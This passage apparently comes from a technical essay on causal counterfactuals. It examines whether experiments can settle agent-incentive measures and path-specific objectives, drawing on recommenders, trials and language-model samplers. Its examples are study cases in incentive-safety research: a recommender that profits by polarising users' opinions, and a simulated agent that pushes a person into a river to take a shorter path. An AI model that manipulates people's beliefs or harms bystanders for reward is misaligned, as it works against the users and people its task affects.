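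Carey acknowledges that response, instrumental control and impact incentives all compare variables across conflicting interventions. He considers this less of a concern when the incentives can be evaluated from the graph alone. He expects that researchers who want to measure an incentive's strength from realistic data will have to assume some independences or find definitions that are easier to test.

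| Concept | Level used in its definition | Do interventions settle it? | When the graph rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Associations under each policy | Yes | *X* is d-separated from all utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and the other observations |
| Value of control | Interventions | Yes | The minimal reduction has no directed path from *X* to utility |
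| Response incentive | Counterfactuals | A shift in decisions under every optimal policy proves it; the lack of a shift doesn't disprove it | The minimal reduction has no directed path from *X* to the decision |
| Instrumental control incentive | Nested counterfactuals | Yes, if there is no recanting witness; otherwise only in some cases | No directed path runs from the decision through *X* to utility |
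| Impact incentive | Counterfactuals | Only if the range of possible average distances lies entirely on one side of the threshold | *X* is not a descendant of the decision, or no utility node is |

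## How can one set of counterfactuals be singled out?

Experiments usually leave a range of answers to a counterfactual question. To get a single answer, an analyst has to add an assumption or find out how the system works.

### Monotonicity

Under monotonicity, a treatment that raises the average outcome never lowers anyone's. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, define it for a binary treatment and outcome. If recovery is at least as common with the pill as without it, then

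$$Y_1(\varepsilon)\ge Y_0(\varepsilon)\quad\text{for every noise setting }\varepsilon.$$

In the earlier trial, 60% of patients recovered with the pill and 40% without it. These results alone allow the share of patients the pill helps to be anything from 20% to 60%. Under monotonicity, the pill harms no one, so it helps 20%, the lower bound, and the other 80% would have the same outcome either way. Monotonicity also minimises the share of patients whose outcome depends on the pill, which *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) calls the pill's counterfactual influence.

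Monotonicity is a convenient assumption for someone who hopes to find no incentive. In the earlier example where both groups of users like politics equally often, it selects the inert model, in which nobody's favourite topic depends on their group. The response incentive on the group then disappears, but only because of the analyst's assumption.

Data can sometimes refute monotonicity, though Oberst and Sontag call it untestable and a trial of a binary treatment can't refute it. In the earlier drug example, fewer patients would survive if everyone took the drug than if nobody did, so under monotonicity the drug saves no one. But the trials and clinic records together show that it would save at least 4% of all patients. Splitting the population can also refute monotonicity, as in the earlier example where moving users to another group shifted the posts of young and older users in opposite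 directions.

### Rank preservation and invertible models

For numerical outcomes, the corresponding assumption is rank preservation: a patient who does better than 30% of patients on one dose would do better than 30% on any other. Analysts can make this assumption without noticing. A common model of a dose *T* and an outcome *Y* is

$$Y=m(T)+U,$$

where *m*(*T*) is the average outcome and *U* is the patient's own deviation from it. De Lara points out that this additive form settles every counterfactual. Alice was 2.8 below average on dose 4, so she would also have been 2.8 below average on dose 6. Changing *m* or the distribution of *U* changes the model's predictions for trials, but patients still keep their ranks. Someone who chose the formula because it fitted the trial has therefore also made an assumption about individuals that the trial can't support.

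More flexible models, including some neural networks, replace the sum with any function that is invertible in the noise, so the noise can be computed exactly from the dose and the outcome. Abduction then leaves no uncertainty about Alice's noise. But invertibility alone doesn't determine her outcome on another dose, because De Lara's model in which ranks reverse is also invertible.

That model reverses the ranks abruptly at dose 5, which would be impossible if each patient's outcome had to change continuously with the dose. Two patients' curves would have to cross, and at the crossing the patients would have the same outcome on the same dose despite having different noise. The noise could then not be inferred from the dose and outcome, so the model would not be invertible. For a single numerical outcome and a single noise variable, invertibility and continuity therefore imply rank preservation.

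This argument fails with two outcomes. Suppose patients' deviations from average blood pressure and average pulse are independent and have the same normal distribution at every dose. In one model, each patient keeps both deviations whatever the dose. In another, the pair of deviations gradually rotates as the dose rises, so that a patient with high blood pressure and an average pulse on a low dose has average blood pressure and a high pulse on a high dose. Rotating the deviations doesn't change their joint distribution, so both models fit every trial. Both are also continuous and invertible. A learned model of either kind would therefore give a precise answer about each patient, but better data wouldn't show which was right.

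### The Gumbel-max model

Many outcomes, such as the topic of a post, have no natural order. Suppose a recommender chooses a topic at random, with probabilities that depend on the user's history. The numbers come from an example by Oberst and Sontag.

| | Politics | Sport | Music | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Second history | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A simple program uses inverse transform sampling to choose a topic. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per topic, draws a random number and shows the topic whose segment contains that number. Suppose it shows sport to a user with the first history. If the segments are in the order of the table, the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the second history, the same number would have fallen in the segment for music. But if the program listed film before music, the number would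 have fallen in the segment for film. The order doesn't affect how often each topic appears, so no experiment on the recommender's choices could reveal the order.

Music is also a strange answer, since the second history makes music less likely and sport no less likely. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome *i* occurred, then outcome *j* could have occurred instead only if

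$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where *p* and *p′* are the probabilities before and after the change. The ratio is 1 for sport, 0.83 for music and 2.5 for film, so the user would have seen either sport or film. When there are only two possible outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It draws separate noise for each outcome, adds it to the logarithm of that outcome's probability and picks the highest total:

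$$Y=\arg\max_j\{\log P(Y=j\mid \mathrm{pa}_Y)+g_j\},\qquad g_j=-\log(-\log u_j),$$

where each $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The $g_j$ follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each outcome wins with exactly the right probability. Here is one draw:

| | Politics | Sport | Music | Film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number $u_j$ | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
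| Noise $g_j$ | −0.19 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| Total, first history | −1.57 | **0.11** | −1.12 | −0.58 |
| Total, second history | impossible | 0.11 | −1.30 | **0.34** |

With this noise, the recommender shows sport after the first history and would have shown film after the second. Other noise draws also produce sport after the first history. In 77% of those draws, the recommender would also have shown sport after the second history, and in 23% it would have shown film.

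Oberst and Sontag used the model to examine a treatment policy for simulated patients with sepsis. Two standard methods predicted that the policy would do better than the simulated doctors, but it did much worse. The model's counterfactuals were just as optimistic, implying that 10% of the patients had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. Though wrong, these counterfactuals were useful for finding the mistake because they gave a reviewer particular cases to examine. In one case, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, because the model of the disease left out blood sugar.

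### Other mechanisms with the same property

In 2019, Oberst and Sontag knew of no other mechanism that satisfied stability and could reproduce any set of probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers later found some.

In the recommender example, very different counterfactuals can satisfy stability and give the right percentages. Everyone who saw sport after the first history could see sport again after the second, while film gains the users who had seen politics and a few who had seen music. Alternatively, everyone who saw sport could switch to film, while everyone who had seen politics switches to sport. Stability therefore allows the probability of a switch from sport to film to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the figure of 23% comes entirely from the Gumbel formula.

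Lorberbom and others proposed a way to learn mechanisms of this kind in 2021. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, these alternatives can serve a particular purpose, such as making estimates less variable, and may give different counterfactuals. An analyst can choose a mechanism to suit the task, but training it for that purpose doesn't reveal how the real system works.

Stability is also open to question. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, discuss when it is appropriate. As Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) summarise Haugh and Singal's objections in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, whether stability is reasonable depends on the application, and it can permit some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

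Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel-max model with a uniqueness result. Suppose a system gives each of three or more options a score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score and picks the option with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this as a model of human choice in 1927. If the scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, only Gumbel noise makes the system choose each option with the right probability. This result supports the Gumbel-max model only if the system chooses in this way, which an engineer can check for a program but nobody can check for the progress of a disease.

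### Choosing the joint distribution openly

De Lara's *normalisation* separates what experiments establish from what the analyst assumes. For a treatment and a numerical outcome, it has three steps:

1. For each treatment, use the experimental results to find the increasing function that turns a standard normal score into an outcome with the right distribution.
2. Choose how each patient's scores under different treatments are related, for example by setting their correlation.
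3. Convert the scores into outcomes with the functions from the first step.

Only the second step involves a counterfactual assumption. In the pill trial, a patient recovers with the pill if her score for that case is in the top 60%, and without it if her other score is in the top 40%. The correlation between the scores then determines how many patients the pill helps and harms:

| Correlation | Pill helps | Pill harms | Outcome depends on the pill |
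|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 0 | 36% | 16% | 52% |
| −1 | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Every row gives the trial's recovery rates of 60% and 40%. An analyst can change the correlation without refitting anything, and readers can see what she assumed.

They may still have no reason to accept it, since the trial can't justify choosing one correlation over another. Small departures from 1 also matter more than they seem to. In the example of the two equally political groups, a correlation of 1 means nobody's topic depends on her group. A correlation of 0.9 means 14% of users would have had a different topic in the other group, so the recommender has a response incentive on the group.

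The method also requires the outcomes to have an order. For politics, sport, music and film, the analyst would have to invent one. With a correlation of 1, the method would then reproduce inverse transform sampling, including its arbitrary dependence on that order.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who doesn't want to choose one set of counterfactuals can report the whole range of values that a counterfactual probability could take. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013, first published in 1994) gives a general procedure for finding it. The analyst lists every possible function from a variable's parents to its value, treats the share of people with each function as unknown, and requires the shares to reproduce the known probabilities. The analyst then finds the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual probability that the shares allow.

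If that probability is a weighted sum of the unknown shares, linear programming finds the exact bounds. But in general it involves products of shares for different variables, such as the share of users whose opinions would change and the share whose clicks would respond. The search may then stop at a local optimum and give a range that is too narrow. The problem also grows quickly with the number of parents, since a binary variable has 4 possible functions with one binary parent and 65,536 with four. Haugh and Singal nevertheless computed bounds for a breast cancer model that changes over time and has hidden states.

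The width of the range depends on the recovery rates. For a binary treatment and outcome, the range for the share of people the treatment helps is 50 percentage points wide if the recovery rate is 50% both with and without treatment, but only 5 points wide if it is 5% without treatment and 50% with it. If each recovery rate were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the average width would be about 17 points. The range for the share whose outcome depends on the treatment is always twice as wide. Even a wide range can be enough to establish whether an incentive is present. In the grade example, the prediction depended on race for between 60% and 100% of students, which was enough to establish a response incentive.

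Gresele and colleagues narrow the range by combining studies of different causes, even if no study measured those causes together. Take the earlier pill that could be inert or flip everyone's outcome. Suppose that in a second study, some patients, chosen at random, take the pill. Nobody records who took it, but everyone with a certain gene recovers and nobody else does. Then the pill can't affect anyone's recovery.

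### Reading the functions from the code

For software, one can often look up the mechanism instead of assuming it. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and a sampler then picks one at random. Chatzi and colleagues use a Gumbel-max sampler and save the state of the random number generator at every token. They can then change an earlier word and rerun the rest with the original noise. Restarting with the same seed isn't enough, because generation now begins partway through the text and would use the random numbers originally used for earlier tokens.

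In one example, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the text that followed with the same noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but the story then diverged and ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. With fresh noise, the story changed after a few tokens. Across 4,000 edited replies to real users' questions, reusing the noise also gave text closer to the original than fresh noise did.

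Such results depend on how an engineer coded the sampler. Chatzi and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverse transform sampling, and the counterfactual text was less similar to the original. Any given text has the same probability under both samplers, so users couldn't detect a switch from one to the other, but the switch would change the answer to "what would the model have written?" Similarly, if an agent's policy is randomised, knowing all the weights of its neural network isn't enough to determine how its decisions would have differed.

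Chatzi and colleagues also looked for bias by having a model invent census records, then changing each person's sex while replaying the noise. Most women's incomes would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men, and most men's would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, although the two groups had identical median incomes. Rerunning the model with fresh noise could also reveal such an average effect. Replaying the noise adds a comparison for each invented person, and that comparison again depends on the sampler.

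### When nobody saved the noise

Ravfogel and colleagues work with texts whose noise is unknown. At each token, they draw a total (score plus noise) for the word that appeared and lower totals for all the other words, then subtract the model's scores to recover possible noise. They then run a modified model with that noise. If the modification had no effect, the text would stay the same.

They used this to check whether editing a model has side effects. One edit was supposed to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. On sentences that began with the first words of unrelated Wikipedia sentences, this edit and a similar one about koalas still changed about 10–15% of the text. The other methods they tried changed more. They also generated counterfactual versions of 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, and only 54.6% of these versions placed it in Rome. Some also changed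 other details, such as who founded the museum and when.

If the original program used a Gumbel-max sampler, this procedure recovers noise that could have produced the text, but for any other sampler the Gumbel-max model is again an assumption. It is also an assumption for text that people wrote. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies recovered noise to student writing and finds that the noise can be used to adjust how closely a new text resembles the original. This is useful for generating examples, but the language model is only a stand-in for the student, so the result doesn't establish what the student would have written.

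### What the code of an agent leaves open

A recommender's code shows how its policy uses random numbers, but not what the recommender would have observed if a user had been in the other group.

If the users are simulated, the simulator's code determines the counterfactuals. Suppose two engineers build simulators from the same data, in which half of each group prefers politics. One engineer assigns each user's preferred topic by coin toss. The other does the same but reverses the result for users in the second group, perhaps because of how she organised her code. Both simulators match the data equally well, but the recommender has a response incentive on the group only in the second simulator. Each answer is correct for its simulator, but neither establishes whether the incentive exists with real users.

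Even within one simulator, the way the code handles random numbers can affect the counterfactuals. If all variables take their numbers from a single sequence, a change that makes the program draw one extra number shifts every later draw. Changing a user's group could then alter her simulated mood even though no line of code makes mood depend on group. Giving each variable its own sequence prevents this and matches Everitt and colleagues' requirement that each variable have its own independent noise.

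## Can the counterfactuals be tested or avoided?

Dawid thought statisticians should avoid untestable assumptions about individuals. He argued in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) that nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment she didn't receive, or check a model's assumptions about it, even though the model's conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considered counterfactuals unnecessary for predicting a treatment's effects, and potentially misleading.

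Dawid distinguished two questions about aspirin. Someone with a headache may ask whether aspirin will help, which a trial can answer. Someone whose headache has gone may ask whether the aspirin cured it, which depends on whether the headache would have lasted without it. Dawid accepted that the second question matters, but considered it untestable.

He also proposed a general rule, which he called Jeffreys's Law, that models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation can tell them apart. Value of information and value of control satisfy this rule because they are always the same in interventionally equivalent models. The response incentive violates it in the earlier example where a user's favourite topic may depend on her group. The inert and flipping models predict the same results for every experiment, but only the flipping model has a response incentive on the group.

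### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, answered that scientific laws also imply counterfactuals. Ohm's law, for example, implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been at a higher current. Physicists can test the law even though nobody can pass two currents through a resistor at once. Pearl proposed a similar test for aspirin, by giving it to the same people over several headaches and checking whether those who recovered after taking it before are more likely than average to benefit again.

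This works only if whatever determines how a person responds stays the same over time. Suppose the streaming service from the earlier example plays a user one song today and the other tomorrow. If her coin represents a lasting trait, her mood will change in the flipping model and stay the same in the inert model, so two days are enough to tell the models apart. But if the coin is tossed again each day, her mood will differ between the two days half the time in both models.

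Pearl also argued that untestable assumptions are harmless if they make no practical difference, and that if they do, we can test them by checking whether decisions based on them turn out well. But whether a decision was right sometimes depends on the counterfactual itself. A regulator might fine the recommender's owner on the grounds that users would have seen different posts if they had belonged to another group. Events after the fine may never show whether this was true.

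His case for *asking* such questions is stronger. He challenged Dawid to express the question about the cured headache without counterfactuals. Someone who wants to know whether a program rejected her because of her race faces the same difficulty, since she can't tell from average rejection rates.

Pearl accepted a limit on which questions to ask, but not on which models to use. A model may contain untestable parts as long as data can answer the question at hand. By this standard, an instrumental control incentive is acceptable when experiments determine its nested counterfactual. The response incentive on the group does not meet the standard because experiments do not determine it.

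Shpitser and Pearl add that one needs a theory of counterfactuals to tell which counterfactuals are testable. They also point out that experiments determine every counterfactual in linear models. But a trial can show only that the *average* outcome rises in a straight line with the dose, not that every patient's outcome does. The dispute has since extended to medical decisions, where *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) calls the approach of Pearl and others "dangerously misguided".

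### Keeping to one intervention at a time

In 2013, Thomas Richardson and James Robins proposed the single-world intervention graph as a compromise. It keeps potential responses but never combines the results of conflicting interventions.

To draw one, we split the variable *X* we intervene on into two nodes. One node keeps the incoming arrows and represents the value *X* would have had naturally. The other has the fixed value *x* and keeps the outgoing arrows. All descendants of *X* become potential responses. For the recommender that sees a user's topic, this gives *x* → $O_x$ → $D_x$, with the user's natural group *X* as a separate node. We can then use d-separation to read independences off the graph.

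The graph contains $D_x$ but not $D$, so it can't express a response incentive, which compares $D_x$ with $D$ for the same user. It can express how the posts shown to members of one group would change on average if they belonged to the other. In the flipping model, the average post stays the same even though every user's post changes.

Richardson and Robins also drop an assumption that the instrumental control incentive relies on. In a SCIM of posts, opinions and clicks with no other common cause, independent noise implies that

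$$U_{D=1,\,O=o}\quad\text{is independent of}\quad O_{D=0}.$$

In other words, how a user would click after a polarising post, given some opinion, is unrelated to the opinion she would have had after a neutral post. An ordinary trial can't test this because no user sees both posts.

The earlier variant illustrates how much depends on this assumption. In it, 10% of users become polarised after a neutral post and 50% after a polarising one. After a polarising post, 70% of users would click if polarised and 30% if not. Under the assumption, if users saw the polarising post but held the opinions they would have had after the neutral one, 34% would click.

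Suppose a hidden trait affects opinions only after the neutral post, and clicks only after the polarising post. Neither group in a trial would show any sign of a common cause. The rate is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 if the 10% who become polarised after a neutral post click only when polarised, and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if they click only when *not* polarised. Without the assumption, the rate could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. This whole range is below the actual rate of 0.5, so the recommender has the incentive regardless, but in a closer case the data might not be enough to tell whether the incentive exists.

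A SCIM requires the modeller to draw this trait as a node, but the trial provides no evidence that it exists. Single-world graphs therefore show which conclusions go beyond the trial, but they do not provide a new definition of incentives. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) similarly describes these graphs as a useful graphical tool rather than a foundation for counterfactuals.

### Splitting the decision

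The separable effects approach replaces the nested counterfactual with an experiment. It splits a decision into components that act along different paths and sets each one separately. For example, if the nicotine in cigarettes affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances don't affect blood pressure, an experiment with nicotine-free cigarettes would measure how much smoking harms the heart in other ways.

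Applied to the recommender, this means splitting the post *D* into $D_O$, the part that affects opinions, and $D_U$, the part that affects clicks directly. Normally both parts have the same value. To test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion, we compare

$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(D_O=0,D_U=1)]\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}[U\mid \mathrm{do}(D_O=1,D_U=1)].$$

In the original polarisation example, these are 0.3 and 0.5, the same values the nested counterfactual gave. Each user takes part only once. The experiment would also reveal the hidden trait, because it combines the opinion process after a neutral post with the click process after a polarising one, so it would show where the answer lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

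The experiment is possible only if the components exist and act separately. Suppose a polarising post has an off-putting headline and a one-sided text. If the headline affects only clicks, and the text affects clicks only by changing opinions, the platform can pair the off-putting headline with a neutral text. If the same sentences both annoy and persuade people, the platform can't separate the effects. With simulated users, an engineer can always pass different posts to the opinion function and the click function, but this shows only what the simulated users would do.

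Splitting the song into components doesn't help in the streaming service example, because the causal paths divide only after the song has affected the user's mood, which makes mood a recanting witness. But where a decision can be split, separable effects can replace the counterfactual in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The modeller adds the decision's components to the graph and compares two ordinary interventions, separately for each decision context.

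### Drawing the variable at random

Randomised interventional effects don't require splitting the decision. We give each user a value $G_d$ drawn at random from the distribution of *X* after another decision *d*, rather than the value she herself would have had after *d*. Experiments determine the resulting average, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X=G_d}]$, even when there is a recanting witness.

However, the random value may differ from the one the user would have had. In the streaming example, a playlist drawn at random suits only half the users, so the service earns 0.6 in both models instead of the actual 1.1. The nested counterfactual gave 1.1 in the inert model and 0.1 in the flipping model.

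Comparing the random draw with actual utility is therefore a poor test for an incentive. Utility falls from 1.1 to 0.6 even in the inert model, where the song has no effect on anyone's playlist. The fall comes entirely from breaking the match between playlist and mood, and it would be the same if the graph had no arrow from song to mood.

We can avoid this problem by comparing two random draws, one from the distribution after each decision. This makes the result zero whenever the graph has no path from the decision through *X* to utility, so the graphical test still never misses an incentive. But it can still disagree with the nested counterfactual in either direction:

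| Example | Change with the nested counterfactual | One random draw compared with actual utility | Two random draws compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, inert model | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Streaming, flipping model | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Posts polarise only susceptible users, but opinions affect only other users' clicks | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The last row comes from the earlier example in which ignoring susceptibility made an incentive appear where there was none. The random draw gives some non-susceptible users opinions that no post could have given them. Drawing separately for susceptible and non-susceptible users corrects this.

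If there is no recanting witness and the analyst draws separately for each setting of the variables the decision can't affect, the random draw gives the same result as the mediation formula, and therefore as the nested counterfactual. Otherwise it measures what the agent would gain from a change in the overall distribution of *X*. A designer may want to know this about opinions on a platform, but it doesn't show that the agent's decision affects utility through anyone's opinion.

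### Which counterfactuals can an experimenter sample?

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which counterfactual distributions one can sample directly. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions produces samples from it in every model with the given graph.

They allow *counterfactual randomisation* as well as measuring variables and running ordinary randomised trials. Here the experimenter changes the value of *X* that one of its children in the graph receives, while *X* itself and its other children keep their natural values.

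In one example, auditors check whether software that issues speeding tickets from traffic video is biased against certain car colours. Colour might also affect speed, if other drivers react differently to a red car. The auditors edit the video so that a blue car looks red but keeps the speed it had as a blue car, which creates a nested counterfactual. This works because the software gets the car's colour only from the pixels.

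An experimenter can also set two inputs at once. Suppose a college uses one model for admissions and another for scholarships, and applicants' names are the only sign of their race. The college can send the two models copies of the same application with different names on them. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains that one can sample a particular combination of inputs by randomising them and keeping only the cases that match it.

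Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated 1,000 classifiers trained to satisfy fairness measures based on ordinary interventions. Nearly half still had a disparity of more than 5 percentage points on a counterfactual measure that combined the models' responses to different races. Classifiers trained to satisfy the counterfactual measure almost always did so.

The main constraint is that each person can go through each causal process only once. A patient who has reacted to a drug can take an antidote, but her body may have changed, so a second trial isn't a rerun of the first. To find out whether a counterfactual is realizable, an experimenter lists every variable needed to produce it and the intervention under which each is needed. If any variable appears under two different interventions, the counterfactual is not realizable, even if the experimenter can randomise every arrow separately.

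For the incentive on opinion, the list contains the opinion after a neutral post and the clicks after a polarising post with that opinion. Each variable appears once, so the same experiment that splits the post could in principle realize the counterfactual. For the incentive on the playlist, mood appears twice, once after each song, so no experiment can sample the counterfactual. A response incentive requires the same decision with and without a change to *X*, so the decision appears twice.

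Software is an exception, because an engineer can rerun a program with the same random numbers. But rerunning it doesn't show what the program would have observed if a user had been in another group.

An experimenter can also record what someone was about to choose before randomising what she does. In another simulation, a user tries to stay within her daily limit on a social media platform that exploits her habits. She succeeds 65% of the time if she follows her inclination to use her phone or her computer, and 70% if she picks at random. If she notes her inclination and then picks whichever device works better when she has that inclination, she succeeds 75% of the time. Checking which adverts she gets on a randomly chosen device before deciding raises this to 80%.

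One could describe her inclination and the adverts as ordinary observations made before a decision, without mentioning counterfactuals. Raghavan and Bareinboim reply that a learning algorithm does far worse if it treats these observations only as context. This shows that the counterfactual description is useful for designing an algorithm, but Dawid's approach may still be able to represent the same choice.

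Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, proved that if a counterfactual isn't realizable even in principle, one can't calculate it exactly from any graph and any amount of realizable data without further assumptions about the functions. The proof assumes that every outcome has positive probability, so it doesn't rule out the earlier cases where a rate of 0% or 100% determined the answer. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) accordingly lists the share of people a treatment harms as something to assume rather than measure, and assuming that share is zero gives monotonicity.

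The additional data can still narrow the range enough to support a decision. In a simulated addiction programme, the average benefit of counselling estimated from ordinary data was between −1.3 and 1.6 on the researchers' scale. When the data also recorded whom the programme would normally have counselled, the range was 5.7 to 11.6 for people it would have left out and −2.5 to −0.1 for people it would have counselled. The programme should therefore counsel only the people it would normally leave out.

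### Changing the past instead of the laws

All the counterfactuals so far keep the noise fixed and change a variable's function. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) instead keep every function fixed and look for a different noise setting, as close as possible to the original, that would have produced the hypothetical event.

Their example has three variables, *X* = $\varepsilon_X$, *Y* = *X* + $\varepsilon_Y$ and *Z* = *X* + *Y* + $\varepsilon_Z$. Suppose *X* = 1, *Y* = 2 and *Z* = 2, so the noise terms are 1, 1 and −1. If an intervention had set *Y* to 3, *X* would still have been 1 and *Z* would have been 3. A backtracking counterfactual has to explain why *Y* was 3:

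- If $\varepsilon_Y$ was 2, then *X* = 1 and *Z* = 3.
- If $\varepsilon_X$ was 2, then *X* = 2 and *Z* = 4.
- If both were 1.5, then *X* = 1.5 and *Z* = 3.5.

The analyst therefore has to decide which changes to the noise count as small, in addition to supplying the functions.

Backtracking suits diagnosis, where we want to know what must have been different earlier for the result to be different. Psychologists have found that people switch between backtracking and interventional readings depending on the context. But backtracking doesn't separate causes from effects, which the definition of an incentive requires.

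Suppose the recommender follows the selective policy, showing the polarising post only to susceptible users. A user who isn't susceptible sees the neutral post and clicks at a rate of 0.4. If someone had made the recommender show her the polarising post, her click rate would have been 0.3. On the backtracking reading, she could have seen that post only if she had been susceptible, in which case it would have polarised her and her click rate would have been 0.7. This reading therefore wrongly implies that the polarising post would have raised her click rate.

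Backtracking would also produce response incentives on variables that can't affect the decision. Suppose a user's taste determines both her history and which newsletter she reads. A different newsletter then implies a different taste, and so possibly a different history and a different post. But changing her newsletter would not change the post if the recommender can't see which one she reads.

Backtracking does not avoid the untestable assumptions either. A user's group has no causes in the inert and flipping models, so the smallest change that puts her in the other group leaves the coin for her topic unchanged. Her topic then changes in the flipping model and stays the same in the inert model, as it does under an intervention.

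## What do harm, intention and path-specific objectives require?

Researchers have used structural causal influence models to design safer training objectives, to measure the harm an agent causes and to define its intentions. All three require comparing what happens under the agent's decision with what would have happened to the same people under another decision. Experiments don't always determine such comparisons.

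### Rewarding only some effects of a decision

Designers sometimes don't want an agent to gain by changing a variable, such as a person's political beliefs, but can't say which values of it would be good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a variable "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They propose training the agent on an objective that leaves out whatever the agent gains through the delicate variable.

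To construct such a path-specific objective, the designer picks a default decision $\bar d$. The objective then scores each possible decision *d* as if the delicate variable *Z* had the value it would have had after the default:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{U}_{d,\,Z_{\bar d}}\big].$$

In the polarisation example, opinion is the delicate variable and the neutral post is the default. Nobody becomes polarised after a neutral post, so *O* = 0 for every user, and the click rate 0.4 − 0.1*D* + 0.4*O* becomes 0.4 − 0.1*D*. The recommender now does best by choosing the neutral post, *D* = 0, instead of the polarising one.

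The new objective doesn't penalise the recommender for changing opinions. If the polarising post also attracted clicks directly, so that *U* = 0.4 + 0.1*D* + 0.4*O*, the objective would become 0.4 + 0.1*D*. The recommender would show the polarising post and polarise half its users as a side effect.

The choice of default can also change which post is optimal. Suppose polarisation increases clicks only on polarising posts, so that *U* = 0.4 − 0.1*D* + 0.4*DO*. With the neutral post as the default, the objective is again 0.4 − 0.1*D*. With the polarising post as the default, half of all users count as polarised whatever the recommender shows, so the objective averages 0.4 + 0.1*D* and is higher for the polarising post. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate that policy, they can forecast how the variable usually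 changes, or hold it at its current value.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in two simulations. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1, while a short path earns 10 but is blocked by a person whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent trained as if the person always stayed on the path takes the long path. But if this agent accidentally pushes the person in while acting at random, it then takes the short path, because the objective only stops it from planning to use the person's position.

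In the second simulation, a recommender served ten types of users, who became more interested in the topics it showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

### When experiments cannot determine the objective

The objective is a nested counterfactual, like the quantity that defines an instrumental control incentive. In the polarisation example, experiments can determine it. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't determine it when an action has effects over several time steps. This is because the state just after the action is a recanting witness, meaning that it affects later rewards both through the delicate variable and by other paths.

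The earlier example of a streaming service, whose software picks a playlist to match the user's mood, shows how much this can matter. The service earns 1 if the playlist suits her, plus 0.1 if it opens with song 0. Let the playlist be the delicate variable and song 1 the default:

| Opening song | Value of the objective if songs don't affect mood | Value of the objective if the other song would reverse each user's mood |
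|---|---|---|
| Song 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Song 1 | 1 | 1 |

The values for song 0 were calculated earlier. After song 1, each user gets the playlist she would have had anyway, so the playlist suits her in both models. The agent should therefore open with song 0 in one model and song 1 in the other, even though every intervention gives the same distribution of outcomes in both. A designer who wants to train the agent on this objective can't find out from experiments which song the agent should open with.

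Removing the incentive takes less knowledge than calculating the objective exactly. If designers replace the delicate variable with any value the decision can't affect, the agent's objective no longer has a path from the decision through that variable to utility. Even a poor estimate of the default value achieves this, though it may lead the agent to choose badly in other respects. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals work this way, including one that scores a recommender using a frozen model of its users' preferences.

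### Predictions for cases that never occur

In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Gorman raised a different objection, to an earlier proposal by Carey and colleagues that a recommender choose posts by predicting what users would click on if their opinions hadn't changed. Armstrong and Gorman applied the proposal to the mobile game described earlier, in which new players face a stronger opponent armed with either a longsword or an expensive mace. The two weapons are equally good, and new players know this at first.

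After losing to the longsword, a newcomer still rates the weapons equally, has begun to learn how to use a sword, and buys the cheaper longsword. Losing to the mace changes both her opinion and her skill, and she buys the mace. To apply the modified objective, the program must predict what she would buy if losing to the mace had changed her skill but not her opinion, a combination that never occurs in its data.

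The data fit equally well whether purchases follow opinions or skill. If the program learned that they follow opinions, it would predict that she buys the longsword, and it would have no reason to choose the opponent with the mace. If it learned that they follow skill, it would predict that she buys the mace and keep choosing the same opponent. If a few unusual players did provide the missing combination, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks, the program would base its treatment of everyone on them.

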